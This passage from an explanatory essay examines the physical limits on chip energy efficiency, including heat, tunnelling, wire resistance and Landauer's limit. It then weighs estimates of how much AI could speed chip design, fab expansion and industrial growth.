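The temperature difference therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The values below assume that q is 100 W/cm² and r is 0.04 °C per W/cm², about the resistance that a few micrometres of glass-like insulation would add.

| Layers | Heat through the top surface | Extra temperature of the bottom layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 W/cm² | 0 °C |
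| 2 | 200 W/cm² | 4 °C |
| 4 | 400 W/cm² | 24 °C |
| 8 | 800 W/cm² | 112 °C |

The Belgian research institute imec simulated a milder case, in which memory is stacked on top of an AI processor instead of beside it. With the same cooling, the processor's peak temperature rose from 69.1 °C to more than 140 °C, according to eeNews Europe's *Imec tackles thermal limits in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Imec (2025) brought it back down to 70.8 °C with several changes, including merging memory dies, cooling both sides of the package and lowering the processor's clock speed. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the lower clock speed makes AI training 28% slower. The stacked package could still do more work per unit of area.

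Imec estimates that moving the power wires to the back of the chip may raise the temperature by about 14 °C, because the thinned silicon spreads less heat sideways.

### Electrons that pass through barriers

Quantum mechanics describes electrons as waves that extend a short way into a barrier, even one they don't have the energy to climb over. If the barrier is thin enough, some electrons appear on the other side. This is called tunnelling, and the share that gets through is roughly

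exp(−2d√(2mΦ)/ħ),

where d is the barrier's thickness, Φ its height, m the effective mass of the electron in the material, and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Because d is in the exponent, a small reduction in thickness causes a large increase in leakage.

Chipmakers first ran into this problem in the insulating film between the gate and the channel. A thinner film gives the gate better control of the channel, but in silicon dioxide, removing 0.2 nm, less than the thickness of one layer of the oxide, increases leakage about tenfold. By the early 2000s the film was down to about 1.2 nm. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium-based oxide, which holds about five times as much charge at the same thickness and voltage, so the film could be thicker and leak less without weakening the gate's control.

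Electrons can also tunnel along the channel from the source, where they enter the transistor, to the drain, where they leave. We assume a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts and an effective mass a fifth that of a free electron, which is typical of silicon.

| Length of the barrier | Share of electrons that tunnel through |
|---|---|
| 15 nm | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10 nm | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 5 nm | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 nm | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

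Heat carries about exp(−0.4/0.0259) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ of electrons over the same barrier. Tunnelling therefore becomes the larger leak when the barrier is shorter than about 5 nm. Today's gates are about 15 nm long, so those in silicon transistors could shrink to about a third of that length before this happens. The limit is lower in materials with heavier electrons. It is about 3.4 nm for an effective mass of 0.5, which is typical of molybdenum disulphide.

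Some transistors use tunnelling to get around the limit of 60 mV per decade. The gate opens and closes a thin barrier that electrons tunnel through. The source material also has no electrons at the energies where high-energy electrons would normally be, so few can leak over the barrier. If such a device needed only 30 mV per decade, engineers could halve the voltage and cut the energy per switch to a quarter. But tunnelling lets through little current even when the transistor is on, which makes it slow.

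Cooling the chip also gets around the limit. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a tenfold change in current takes only 15 mV. But even a perfect refrigerator uses (300 − 77)/77 = 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from 77 K to room temperature. If cooling allowed the chip to run at half the voltage, it would use a quarter of the switching energy, but the chip and refrigerator together would use 3.9/4, or 98%, of the original energy.

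### Wires, stray atoms and new materials

Wires now limit chips at least as much as transistors do. A wire's resistance is its resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-sectional area. Halving the width and height of a wire that crosses the chip quadruples its resistance, while its capacitance stays about the same. Signal delay is proportional to resistance times capacitance, so it also quadruples.

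Copper also becomes a worse conductor in very narrow wires. Its electrons normally travel about 40 nm between collisions. In a wire 12 nm wide, about the size of the finest ones in use, they frequently hit the walls and the boundaries between crystal grains, which raises the resistivity several-fold. The wire also needs a lining to stop the copper from spreading into the insulation. If the lining is 2 nm thick on each side, only 8 of the 12 nm are copper.

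Designers deal with this by using thick, fast wires for long distances and thin ones for short distances, and by adding amplifying gates, called repeaters, along the wires. Markov reported in 2014 that repeaters made up 50–80% of all gates in high-performance chips.

Long wires cost energy too. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, Ho and colleagues found. Sending a bit across 1 mm at 0.7 V therefore takes

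(0.2 × 10⁻¹²) × 0.7² ≈ 10⁻¹³ J,

about as much as a thousand switches of an efficient logic gate. Fetching a bit from ordinary memory takes around 50 times more still. This is the main attraction of stacking memory on the processor, despite the heat.

A different problem comes from dopants, the atoms added to silicon to make it conduct. At a typical concentration of 10¹⁸ dopant atoms per cm³, a cube of silicon 50 nm wide contains 125 on average. They land at random, so the number varies by about √125, or 9%, from one cube to the next. A cube 20 nm wide contains eight on average, give or take 35%. A cube 10 nm wide contains one on average, and 37% of such cubes contain none. Transistors that depended on these atoms would switch at different voltages, and the chip would have to run at a voltage high enough for the transistors that need the most.

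Engineers avoided most of this by redesigning the transistor. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides, which gives the gate so much control that the channel needs almost no dopants. FinFETs also leak less. Ho and colleagues calculate that the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 W if they leaked as much as older, flat ones. At the leakage measured in one type of FinFET, the same number of transistors would waste about 0.01 W, though fast processors use transistors that leak more than that. Atomically precise placement could remove the remaining randomness in dopants, but chipmakers now need it less urgently.

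New materials are the next option. Electrons in ruthenium travel only about 7 nm between collisions, so its resistivity rises less as wires get narrower, and it can do without most of the lining. But its bulk resistivity is four times that of copper, so it only makes sense for the finest wires. Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets three atoms thick that a gate can control very well. Fabs would have to grow these sheets without defects across a whole wafer, attach low-resistance metal contacts, and cover them with an insulator. The insulator is hard to add because atomic layer deposition relies on reactive sites on the surface, and the sheets have almost none.

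It takes years to learn whether a new material or transistor design works with hundreds of existing manufacturing steps and lasts for years in use. Researchers described the FinFET in 2000, and Intel sold the first processors with it in 2012. Hafnium oxide took about a decade to go from research to production. A Swiss team made a good transistor from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide in 2011, but no leading-edge process uses the material yet. The causes of these delays are mostly technical, and shorter trials would help.

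### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. To see why, picture a bit as a box that contains a single gas molecule. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means making sure that it ends up as 0, whatever it was before. You can do this by removing the wall in the middle and pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, so compressing it slowly from v to v/2 takes the work

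∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

The temperature doesn't change, so the molecule has no more energy than before and all the work becomes heat. The second law of thermodynamics guarantees that no other method can do better. At 300 K the limit is

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit.

Markov notes that an experiment confirmed this in 2012. Refrigeration doesn't help. Erasing a colder bit takes less energy, but even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly the energy saved to pump the heat back to room temperature.

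An efficient logic gate uses about 10⁻¹⁶ J per switch, 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Some of that margin is necessary, because a bit must also survive being shaken by heat. The chance that heat flips a bit held by an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/kT) per tick of the clock. Suppose that 30 billion transistors switch two billion times a second for a year, which is 2 × 10²⁷ switches. To expect no more than one error, the barrier has to be

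E = kT × ln(2 × 10²⁷) ≈ 63 kT,

or about 90 times Landauer's limit. Today's logic turns that energy into heat at every switch.

### Two estimates of what remains

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far chips are from Landauer's limit. Forethought, a research organisation, calls it a rough note. It starts from the 3 × 10²⁰ bits that a joule can erase. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, which loses eight bits, and Forethought allows two more for intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, a joule pays for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips manage about 10¹³, so

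(3 × 10¹⁹) / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁶,

or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The starting point is still about right. NVIDIA lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for Rubin, which at 2.3 kW is 7.6 × 10¹² operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues asked how far the present technology can go, so they added up the energy of switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

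"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates how many operations a chip could perform per joule. The estimate depends on the number of transistor switches per operation, the energy each switch uses, and the energy needed to charge one wire at each switch, which is set by the wire's length, its capacitance per unit of length and the voltage. The paper gives each quantity a range and draws thousands of random combinations, which yield a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold gain.

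| Assumption | Ho and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Conventional silicon chips | Any chip that erases bits |
| Starting point | 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule | 10¹³ operations per joule |
| Smallest energy | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit |
| Number per operation | 30 to 3,000 switches (4-bit) | 10 erased bits (8-bit) |
| Wires | 12.5 to 190 nm per switch, at 0.1 to 0.6 V | Ignored |
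| Possible gain | About 200 times | About 3 million times |

Forethought assumes that an operation erases ten bits and that each erasure uses only the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. These two assumptions explain much of the difference. A simple 8-bit multiplier consists of about 120 small circuits, so if each erases one bit, an operation takes 120 erasures. If each erasure also uses the 90 times Landauer's limit that reliable switching needs, the possible gain falls from 3 million times to about 2,800 times. A chip could do better only by recovering energy that today's logic loses as heat. Wires account for much of the remaining difference.

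The estimate of 200 is also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000. It leaves out optical links, computing inside memory, and wires or transistors made of carbon nanotubes, any of which might raise it. The answer also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Rubin does 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 1.7 × 10¹² per joule, only 25% more per joule than the H100 four years earlier, because Nvidia used most of the extra transistors for arithmetic on less precise numbers. At 4 bits, Rubin does 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 300 times.

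Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. The table shows how long the remaining gains would last at that pace and at one doubling every three months.

| Possible gain | Doublings | At two years each | At three months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 6 | 11 years | 1.4 years |
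| 200 times (Ho and colleagues) | 8 | 15 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 2,800 times | 11 | 23 years | 3 years |
| 3 million times (Forethought) | 22 | 43 years | 5.4 years |

If development were eight times faster, it would therefore use up the remaining room for improvement in present technology in about two years. After that, chips could still get cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the price of the chip fell tenfold, electricity would make up half of the total cost, and further savings on manufacturing would matter less and less.

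### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to work out its inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that such gates can carry out any computation. A computer made of them runs forwards, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them.

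To save energy this way, a circuit also has to charge its capacitances slowly and return the charge to the power supply. Charging a capacitance C through a resistance R over a time t wastes about

(RC/t) × CV².

If t is ten times longer, each operation wastes a tenth as much energy. The chip then does a tenth of the work per second at a hundredth of the power. Doing the same work as before takes ten times as many chips, which is unattractive while chips are scarce, but together they use a tenth of the original power. Engineers could also stack many layers of these chips without overheating them.

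Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing because designers would have to rework their circuits to keep the signals precisely in step. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's limit at 4 K, but they didn't scale to large sizes. He also points out that wires and repeaters used 30–60% of the energy in conventional chips, and that reversible logic doesn't save that energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that reversible signalling along wires would need superconductors. That seems too strong, since charging ordinary wires slowly also saves energy, though a long, resistive wire would have to be charged very slowly.

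### Which limits apply first

Physicists have calculated limits far beyond Landauer's. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a computer's greatest possible speed from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but only by turning all its mass into energy. Markov considers such limits too loose to affect practical computers, and argues that engineering limits apply long before them. But engineers can often get around engineering limits. By 2014, fabs were using 193 nm light at the 14 nm node, although optical theory had seemed to rule out printing 65 nm features with it.

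Markov found one fundamental limit that is fairly tight. In t clock ticks, a signal on a flat chip can reach an area proportional to t². The processors in that area can perform at most about t² operations per tick, so no more than about t³ operations can contribute to an answer after t ticks. In a solid block of processors, the limit is t⁴. A calculation that takes at least a million ticks on a flat chip might take about 32,000 in a block, leaving aside constant factors. But the heat a block produces grows with its volume, which increases faster than the surface that removes the heat, so cooling would probably stop engineers from building it long before signal speed did.

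Past forecasts of engineering limits have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The industry expected 10 GHz processors, which never came. Markov repeated a prediction that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay switched off to avoid overheating, but AI processors now run most of their arithmetic units at once because chipmakers kept clock speeds low and data centres installed liquid cooling. The estimate of 200 could be too high or too low for similar reasons.

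The last of those eight doublings will also be harder than the first. In Ho and colleagues' most favourable cases, chips run at 0.1 V and their wires have a tenth of today's capacitance, which probably requires new transistors and new insulating materials. Hafnium oxide and the FinFET each took a decade or more to reach production. To double efficiency every three months, chipmakers would have to bring several changes of that size into production within two years.

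## How far AI could shorten the whole cycle

No chipmaker has introduced new technology that fast, and people who think it could happen expect AI to do most of the work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could add computing power through hardware. AI could improve chip technology by taking over the research and design that people at NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML now do, so the same number of fabs makes better chips. AI and robots could also expand chip production by building and running more fabs, and even mining the raw materials.

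Using AI to improve chips and using it to make more of them are both feedback loops, because the resulting chips can run more AI to do the same work. A chipmaker needs months to bring a new technique into its fabs and many more to make a useful stock of chips with it, while building new fabs takes years.

Forethought also gives rough odds that progress would speed up once AI had completely taken over the work. This would happen if doubling the effort more than doubled the result, because more than twice as much effort would then go into the next doubling, which would come sooner.

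| Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research and design | Many months | 65% |
| Chip research and design, plus AI software | Many months | 75% |
| Building and running chip factories | Years | 80% |
| All of these | Years | 90% |

The 65% probability is based on past returns to hardware research. Forethought estimates that each doubling of spending on this research has led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Data from Bloom and co-authors show a similar ratio. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of chip researchers doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. But those researchers also had more and better laboratories, machines and test wafers, so Forethought expects a smaller return on AI's thinking alone, though still more than one doubling for each doubling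 of effort. The 65% doesn't account for regulation or conflict, and it doesn't indicate how long the first doubling would take.

Readers of the paper objected that "months" is too short for much of chip technology. NVIDIA can often send a new design straight to an existing fab, but a better EUV scanner can't be used until ASML has built it and a chipmaker has refitted or built a fab for it. Forethought concedes this in an appendix and adds that basic materials research can take longer still. It replies that AI will speed up the quick parts first, and that the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones.

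Better designs could keep improving chips for a while without a new manufacturing process. The second revision of OpenAI's Jalapeño gained about 25% in performance per watt this way. But much of the efficiency that silicon chips may still gain depends on new transistors and materials, which fabs have to learn to make.

### A model of one chip project

Wang offers a simple way to calculate how much AI could shorten a single project. Divide the time it takes today into stages. If a stage takes a share w of that time and AI makes it s times faster, it will take w/s. Adding up the stages gives the fraction of the original time that remains:

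R = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + w₅/s₅,

where h is extra time for managing and checking the AI's work, which Wang sets at 3%. The whole project becomes 1/R times faster.

| Stage | Share of time today | Speed-up, conservative | Speed-up, central | Speed-up, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design code | 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
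| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Testing and qualifying the finished design | 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Whole project | 100% | 1.16 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

In the central case,

R = 0.03 + 0.038 + 0.175 + 0.16 + 0.194 + 0.083 = 0.68,

and 1/0.68 = 1.47, so the project takes about a third less time. Wang made up all the shares and stage speed-ups to show how the answer depends on them. They aren't industry averages, and the totals are scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031, not forecasts.

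The model is still useful for comparing improvements. In the central case, the total speed-up is 1.47. Instant chip design would raise it only to 1.56, while halving the time for fabrication, assembly and production test would raise it to 1.71. Instant verification would raise it to almost 2.

If fabrication still takes 20% of the original project time and everything else takes none, the project becomes 1/0.20 = 5 times faster. That is the limit unless AI also speeds up the factory, and the 3% overhead would lower it to 4.3 times.

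The dates of OpenAI's Jalapeño project provide a rough check. The project took about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, then about six months for masks, fabrication and packaging. Those six months were 27% of the time to the first chips, so instant design would have made the project 3.7 times faster. A priority lot that saved 70 days in the fab would have raised this speedup to about six. A full respin would have lowered it to 2.3, because manufacturing would then have taken about a year.

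Wang thinks avoiding respins may therefore matter more than speeding up any one stage. Respins account for 8.7 of the 32.7 months that the project in the earlier example takes on average. An AI that caught every mistake before tape-out would save more than a quarter of the time, even if it designed chips no faster than people do.

The formula assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends, but real teams overlap stages. Speeding up one task saves no time if another would have held up the project anyway. Companies might also use faster tools to attempt more complicated chips, which would need more checking.

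### Gains so far

Suppliers of design software report much larger speed-ups than Wang assumes, but for narrow tasks. Wang collects the following figures.

| Task | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected design and verification work | Up to 10 times more productive | Cadence, 2026 |
| Producing checked design code in a demonstration | Up to 50 times faster | Synopsys, 2026 |
| One round of checking design code | Less than a day instead of five weeks | Cadence, 2026 |
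| Calculating mask patterns | 40–60 times faster | NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys, 2024 |
| Testing some finished chips | 42–74% fewer test items | NXP study, 2024 |

Cadence and Synopsys sell the software, and they chose the tasks and the baselines. The gains can't be multiplied together, and none of them measures the time to finish a chip. Calculating mask patterns faster doesn't speed up writing or inspecting the masks, or shorten the months of wafer processing that follow. The NXP figure counts tests, so the time saved could be much less if the remaining tests are the slow ones.

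The company Verkor let an AI agent design whole circuits. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent turned a 219-word description into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. It measures 70 by 70 µm, so a die of 8 cm² could fit about 160,000 copies.

Two months later, with newer AI models, the agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for language models, based on a paper describing a compression method. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts an ordinary chip project at 18 to 36 months and more than $400 million. Eighteen months is about 13,000 hours, more than 160 times as long as the agent took, but the two projects are hardly comparable. The accelerator would cover an estimated 5.7 mm² on a 16 nm process, less than a hundredth of the area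 of a large AI die. Verkor told the agent to skip error handling, and the company had too few servers to test the full system on more than very short texts. It fitted the design to an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose logic users can rewire, instead of manufacturing it.

Design agents can also handle analogue circuits, which usually take a lot of manual work. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports that agents took 18.9 hours to adapt an existing analogue-to-digital converter to another process, up to the final checks before tape-out. Designing a clock circuit from only a written specification took 52.4 hours. Both designs used an old, openly documented 130 nm process.

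Academic tests suggest that verification is harder to hand over to AI than design. In *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a trial set of ten tasks, three agents all repaired a fault in one part of a design, but a frontier agent did clearly better than the other two at completing the verification of the same kind of design. This matters because verification has the largest share in Wang's model and a missed mistake can force a respin. The best evidence from real projects, the Siemens EDA survey, is also discouraging. First-silicon success fell in 2026 although most participants were already using AI in verification.

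Inside the fab, AI can help decide which lot a free machine should process next. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) reports on work with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to train an AI on detailed simulations of real factory conditions. The AI was rewarded for moving more wafers and keeping machines busy, and penalised for long process times, idle machines and leaving wafers exposed to corrosion. It consistently raised throughput and utilisation in the simulator. Cycle time wasn't one of the goals, and busier machines can mean longer queues, so the result is better evidence that AI can increase a fab's output than that it can finish chips sooner. In real fabs, companies still typically report the 3–5% gains in equipment throughput mentioned earlier.

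Wang's stretch figure of an eightfold speed-up in writing design code seems reachable on this evidence, and even low for small blocks. A fourfold speed-up in verification is much less certain. None of the evidence suggests that AI has shortened fabrication by more than the few per cent that Wang assumes.

### The case for a small effect on production

To produce more chips, chipmakers need more capacity, which shortening one project doesn't provide. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States doubts that AI would help add capacity much faster. Even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimates that world capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would grow by only 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with the 14% a year that the trade association SEMI expects. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots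 would hardly change this.

The range comes from raising the growth rate by 20 to 30%:

14% × 1.2 = 16.8% and 14% × 1.3 = 18.2%.

After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11% more advanced capacity than without such AI.

Physical work and testing hold fabs up, rather than office work. ASML's suppliers have to polish and assemble parts, which takes months however good the plans are. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Engineers have to run real wafers to find defects that no simulation predicts, and at the leading edge this has taken one to two years. Robots would add little inside the fab because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly do repairs. A repair robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin many wafers, so owners would test it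 for months before trusting it.

These delays are real, but the engineer calls the 20–30% a guess based on experience and doesn't derive it from the length of each step. The post also contradicts itself on its main bottleneck, giving ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is right. At 65 a quarter, ASML could double the number of EUV machines in the world in little more than a year, and their supply would hardly be a bottleneck.

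We can test the 14% figure against TSMC's recent growth. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports plans that TSMC shared with its suppliers.

| Process | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Middle of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm, wafers per month | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 nm, wafers per month | Not given | 90,000 | 110,000 |

Under TSMC's reported plans, 3 nm capacity would grow by about 44% in 2026 and by about 68% in the 18 months to mid-2027, or 41% a year. Some of this growth comes from converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. But even if every additional 3 nm wafer replaced a 5 nm one, the new 2 nm lines would add about a third to the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that Epoch AI counted for 3 to 5 nm processes in 2025. This assumes that nearly all the 2 nm lines are added in 2026, since mass production began only at the end of 2025. Including 7 nm lines would lower the increase,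 though probably not to 14%. Other chipmakers may be growing more slowly than TSMC.

Growth in 2026 therefore already seems to exceed what the engineer expects from AI that does all office work, mostly because customers offered more money. This is a good reason to think the 14% baseline is too low. It is weaker evidence about the extra 20–30%, which could still be right for a higher baseline. AI contributed to this expansion mainly by creating demand for chips.

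The same expansion supports the engineer's point about delays. Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* that TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs rose by 90% in about seven months, but its budget for the year rose by only about 15%. The forecast had risen by 25% by the first quarter according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, but by 50% according to other reports. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, and Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that production there will start in the first half of 2028. A company can decide to expand within weeks, but even one as experienced as TSMC then has to wait 15 to 20 months for production to start.

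### The case for an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), argues that AI could eventually remove the labour shortage that causes much of this waiting. Robots would build factories that make more robots, so industry would grow faster and faster.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers. A construction worker could wear a camera and get instant advice, while AI coordinated thousands of people and adjusted the plan as they worked. They estimate that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives roughly ten times the output.

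About half of that gain comes from more workers and the rest from higher productivity. A roughly fivefold rise in productivity would cut the labour needed for a large fab from 35 million hours to 7 million. Doubling the number of workers as well could in principle shorten a 19-month job to two months. Past fab construction suggests a smaller gain. Taiwanese crews, probably the most practised in the world, build at most about twice as fast as American ones. They have presumably already made many of the improvements that an AI would suggest to an average crew, and they still have to wait for concrete and deliveries.

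Robots could then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast they could multiply by comparing the value of a robot's work with its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months.

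Actual doubling would take longer than that, because the price of a robot covers only the use of an existing factory, and to double production the robots would have to build a second one. Building a factory in weeks would cost far more than building it in a year or two, and may not be possible. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years, or about a year or less if AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

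Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer from American government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Input–output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and related tables record the buildings and machines each one owns. Binder assumed that robots did all the work and that industry used its output to make more machines, robots and chips. Under these assumptions, production doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of the output, production would double every 20 months.

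These figures assume the production methods of 2017. Binder expects faster growth once companies redesign production around robots, since current methods suit human hands and human wages. For example, a tool could attach directly to a robot's arm instead of having a handle. Labour would also be cheap, since a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

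Construction delays slow this growth less than one might expect, because companies can build many factories at once. Let K be the amount of machinery in use. Suppose that each unit of machinery makes a units of new machinery a year, and that these come into use after L years. Then

increase in K per year = a × (K as it was L years ago).

If K grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) when the builders started on the machinery now coming into use. Dividing both sides by K gives

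g = a × e^(−gL).

With a = 0.69, machinery would double every year if there were no delay.

| Construction delay | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 41% |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 34% |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 29% |

If the two to three years it takes to build a fab were the only limit, capacity could still grow by a third or more every year. This estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything, nothing wears out, and every input can grow at the same rate.

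The last assumption is the weakest for chips. To double its output every year from 2026, ASML would have to make more than 1,000 EUV machines in 2030, about ten times as many as its current plans suggest. A single company makes all the mirrors for those machines, and national statistics can't show this because they average over thousands of firms. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in general terms that one kind of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest if nothing can replace it.

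Energy could also slow the growth. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make new panels. Another replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double within days, so the limit comes from today's panels. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

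### Premises on which the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement is about timing. The Samsung engineer's forecast covers two to three years, while Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Reaching full automation takes time because suitable robots and the machines that make them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. That is growth of 19% a year, close to the engineer's upper figure of 18.2% for chips. Someone could accept both forecasts for the first few years and still expect a chip boom afterwards.

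They also disagree about whether labour is the scarce input. The engineer thinks that replacing technicians with robots would gain little, because fabs can train technicians quickly, in as little as eight to ten weeks for basic jobs. That seems right for running a fab, but TSMC's shortage of construction workers suggests that cheap robots would help a great deal in building one. Making EUV mirrors depends on a small number of specialists, and it is unclear whether AI could learn their skills and pass them on to robots. Forethought itself expects chip research to be harder to automate than software, partly because experts pass on much of what they know in person.

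Binder argues that a few tasks robots can't do wouldn't matter for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn, but it works badly for a task like polishing EUV mirrors, unless AI can also teach it quickly.

Another dispute is whether slow steps can run in parallel. The engineer is right that intelligence doesn't make concrete harden sooner, though better concrete might. But a month of hardening delays each fab by a month, whether a company builds five or fifty. Similarly, the months it takes to make a mirror don't limit how many the world makes if Zeiss or a competitor can copy the workshop. Yield problems are different, because engineers often have to see the result of one wafer run before they can plan the next.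 A company can avoid most of that learning by copying a working fab exactly, but has to repeat some of it if it redesigns production around robots, as Binder expects. In a fab, the redesign would therefore cause delays before it brought the faster growth Binder expects.

Forethought's fastest scenario avoids many of these problems by assuming that AI software improves enormously within months, before AI starts to transform chipmaking. The improved AI then invents ways to shorten the remaining delays. Neither Binder nor the engineer makes this assumption. The engineer imagines an AI that works ten times as fast as people but still can't predict yield without running wafers.

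The engineer names several developments that would suggest the estimate is too low, such as simulations that replace wafer runs or a way to print chips without EUV. The easiest to watch for is ASML increasing its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Output would pass 200 if it doubled every year, but ASML plans to reach only about half that number in 2028.
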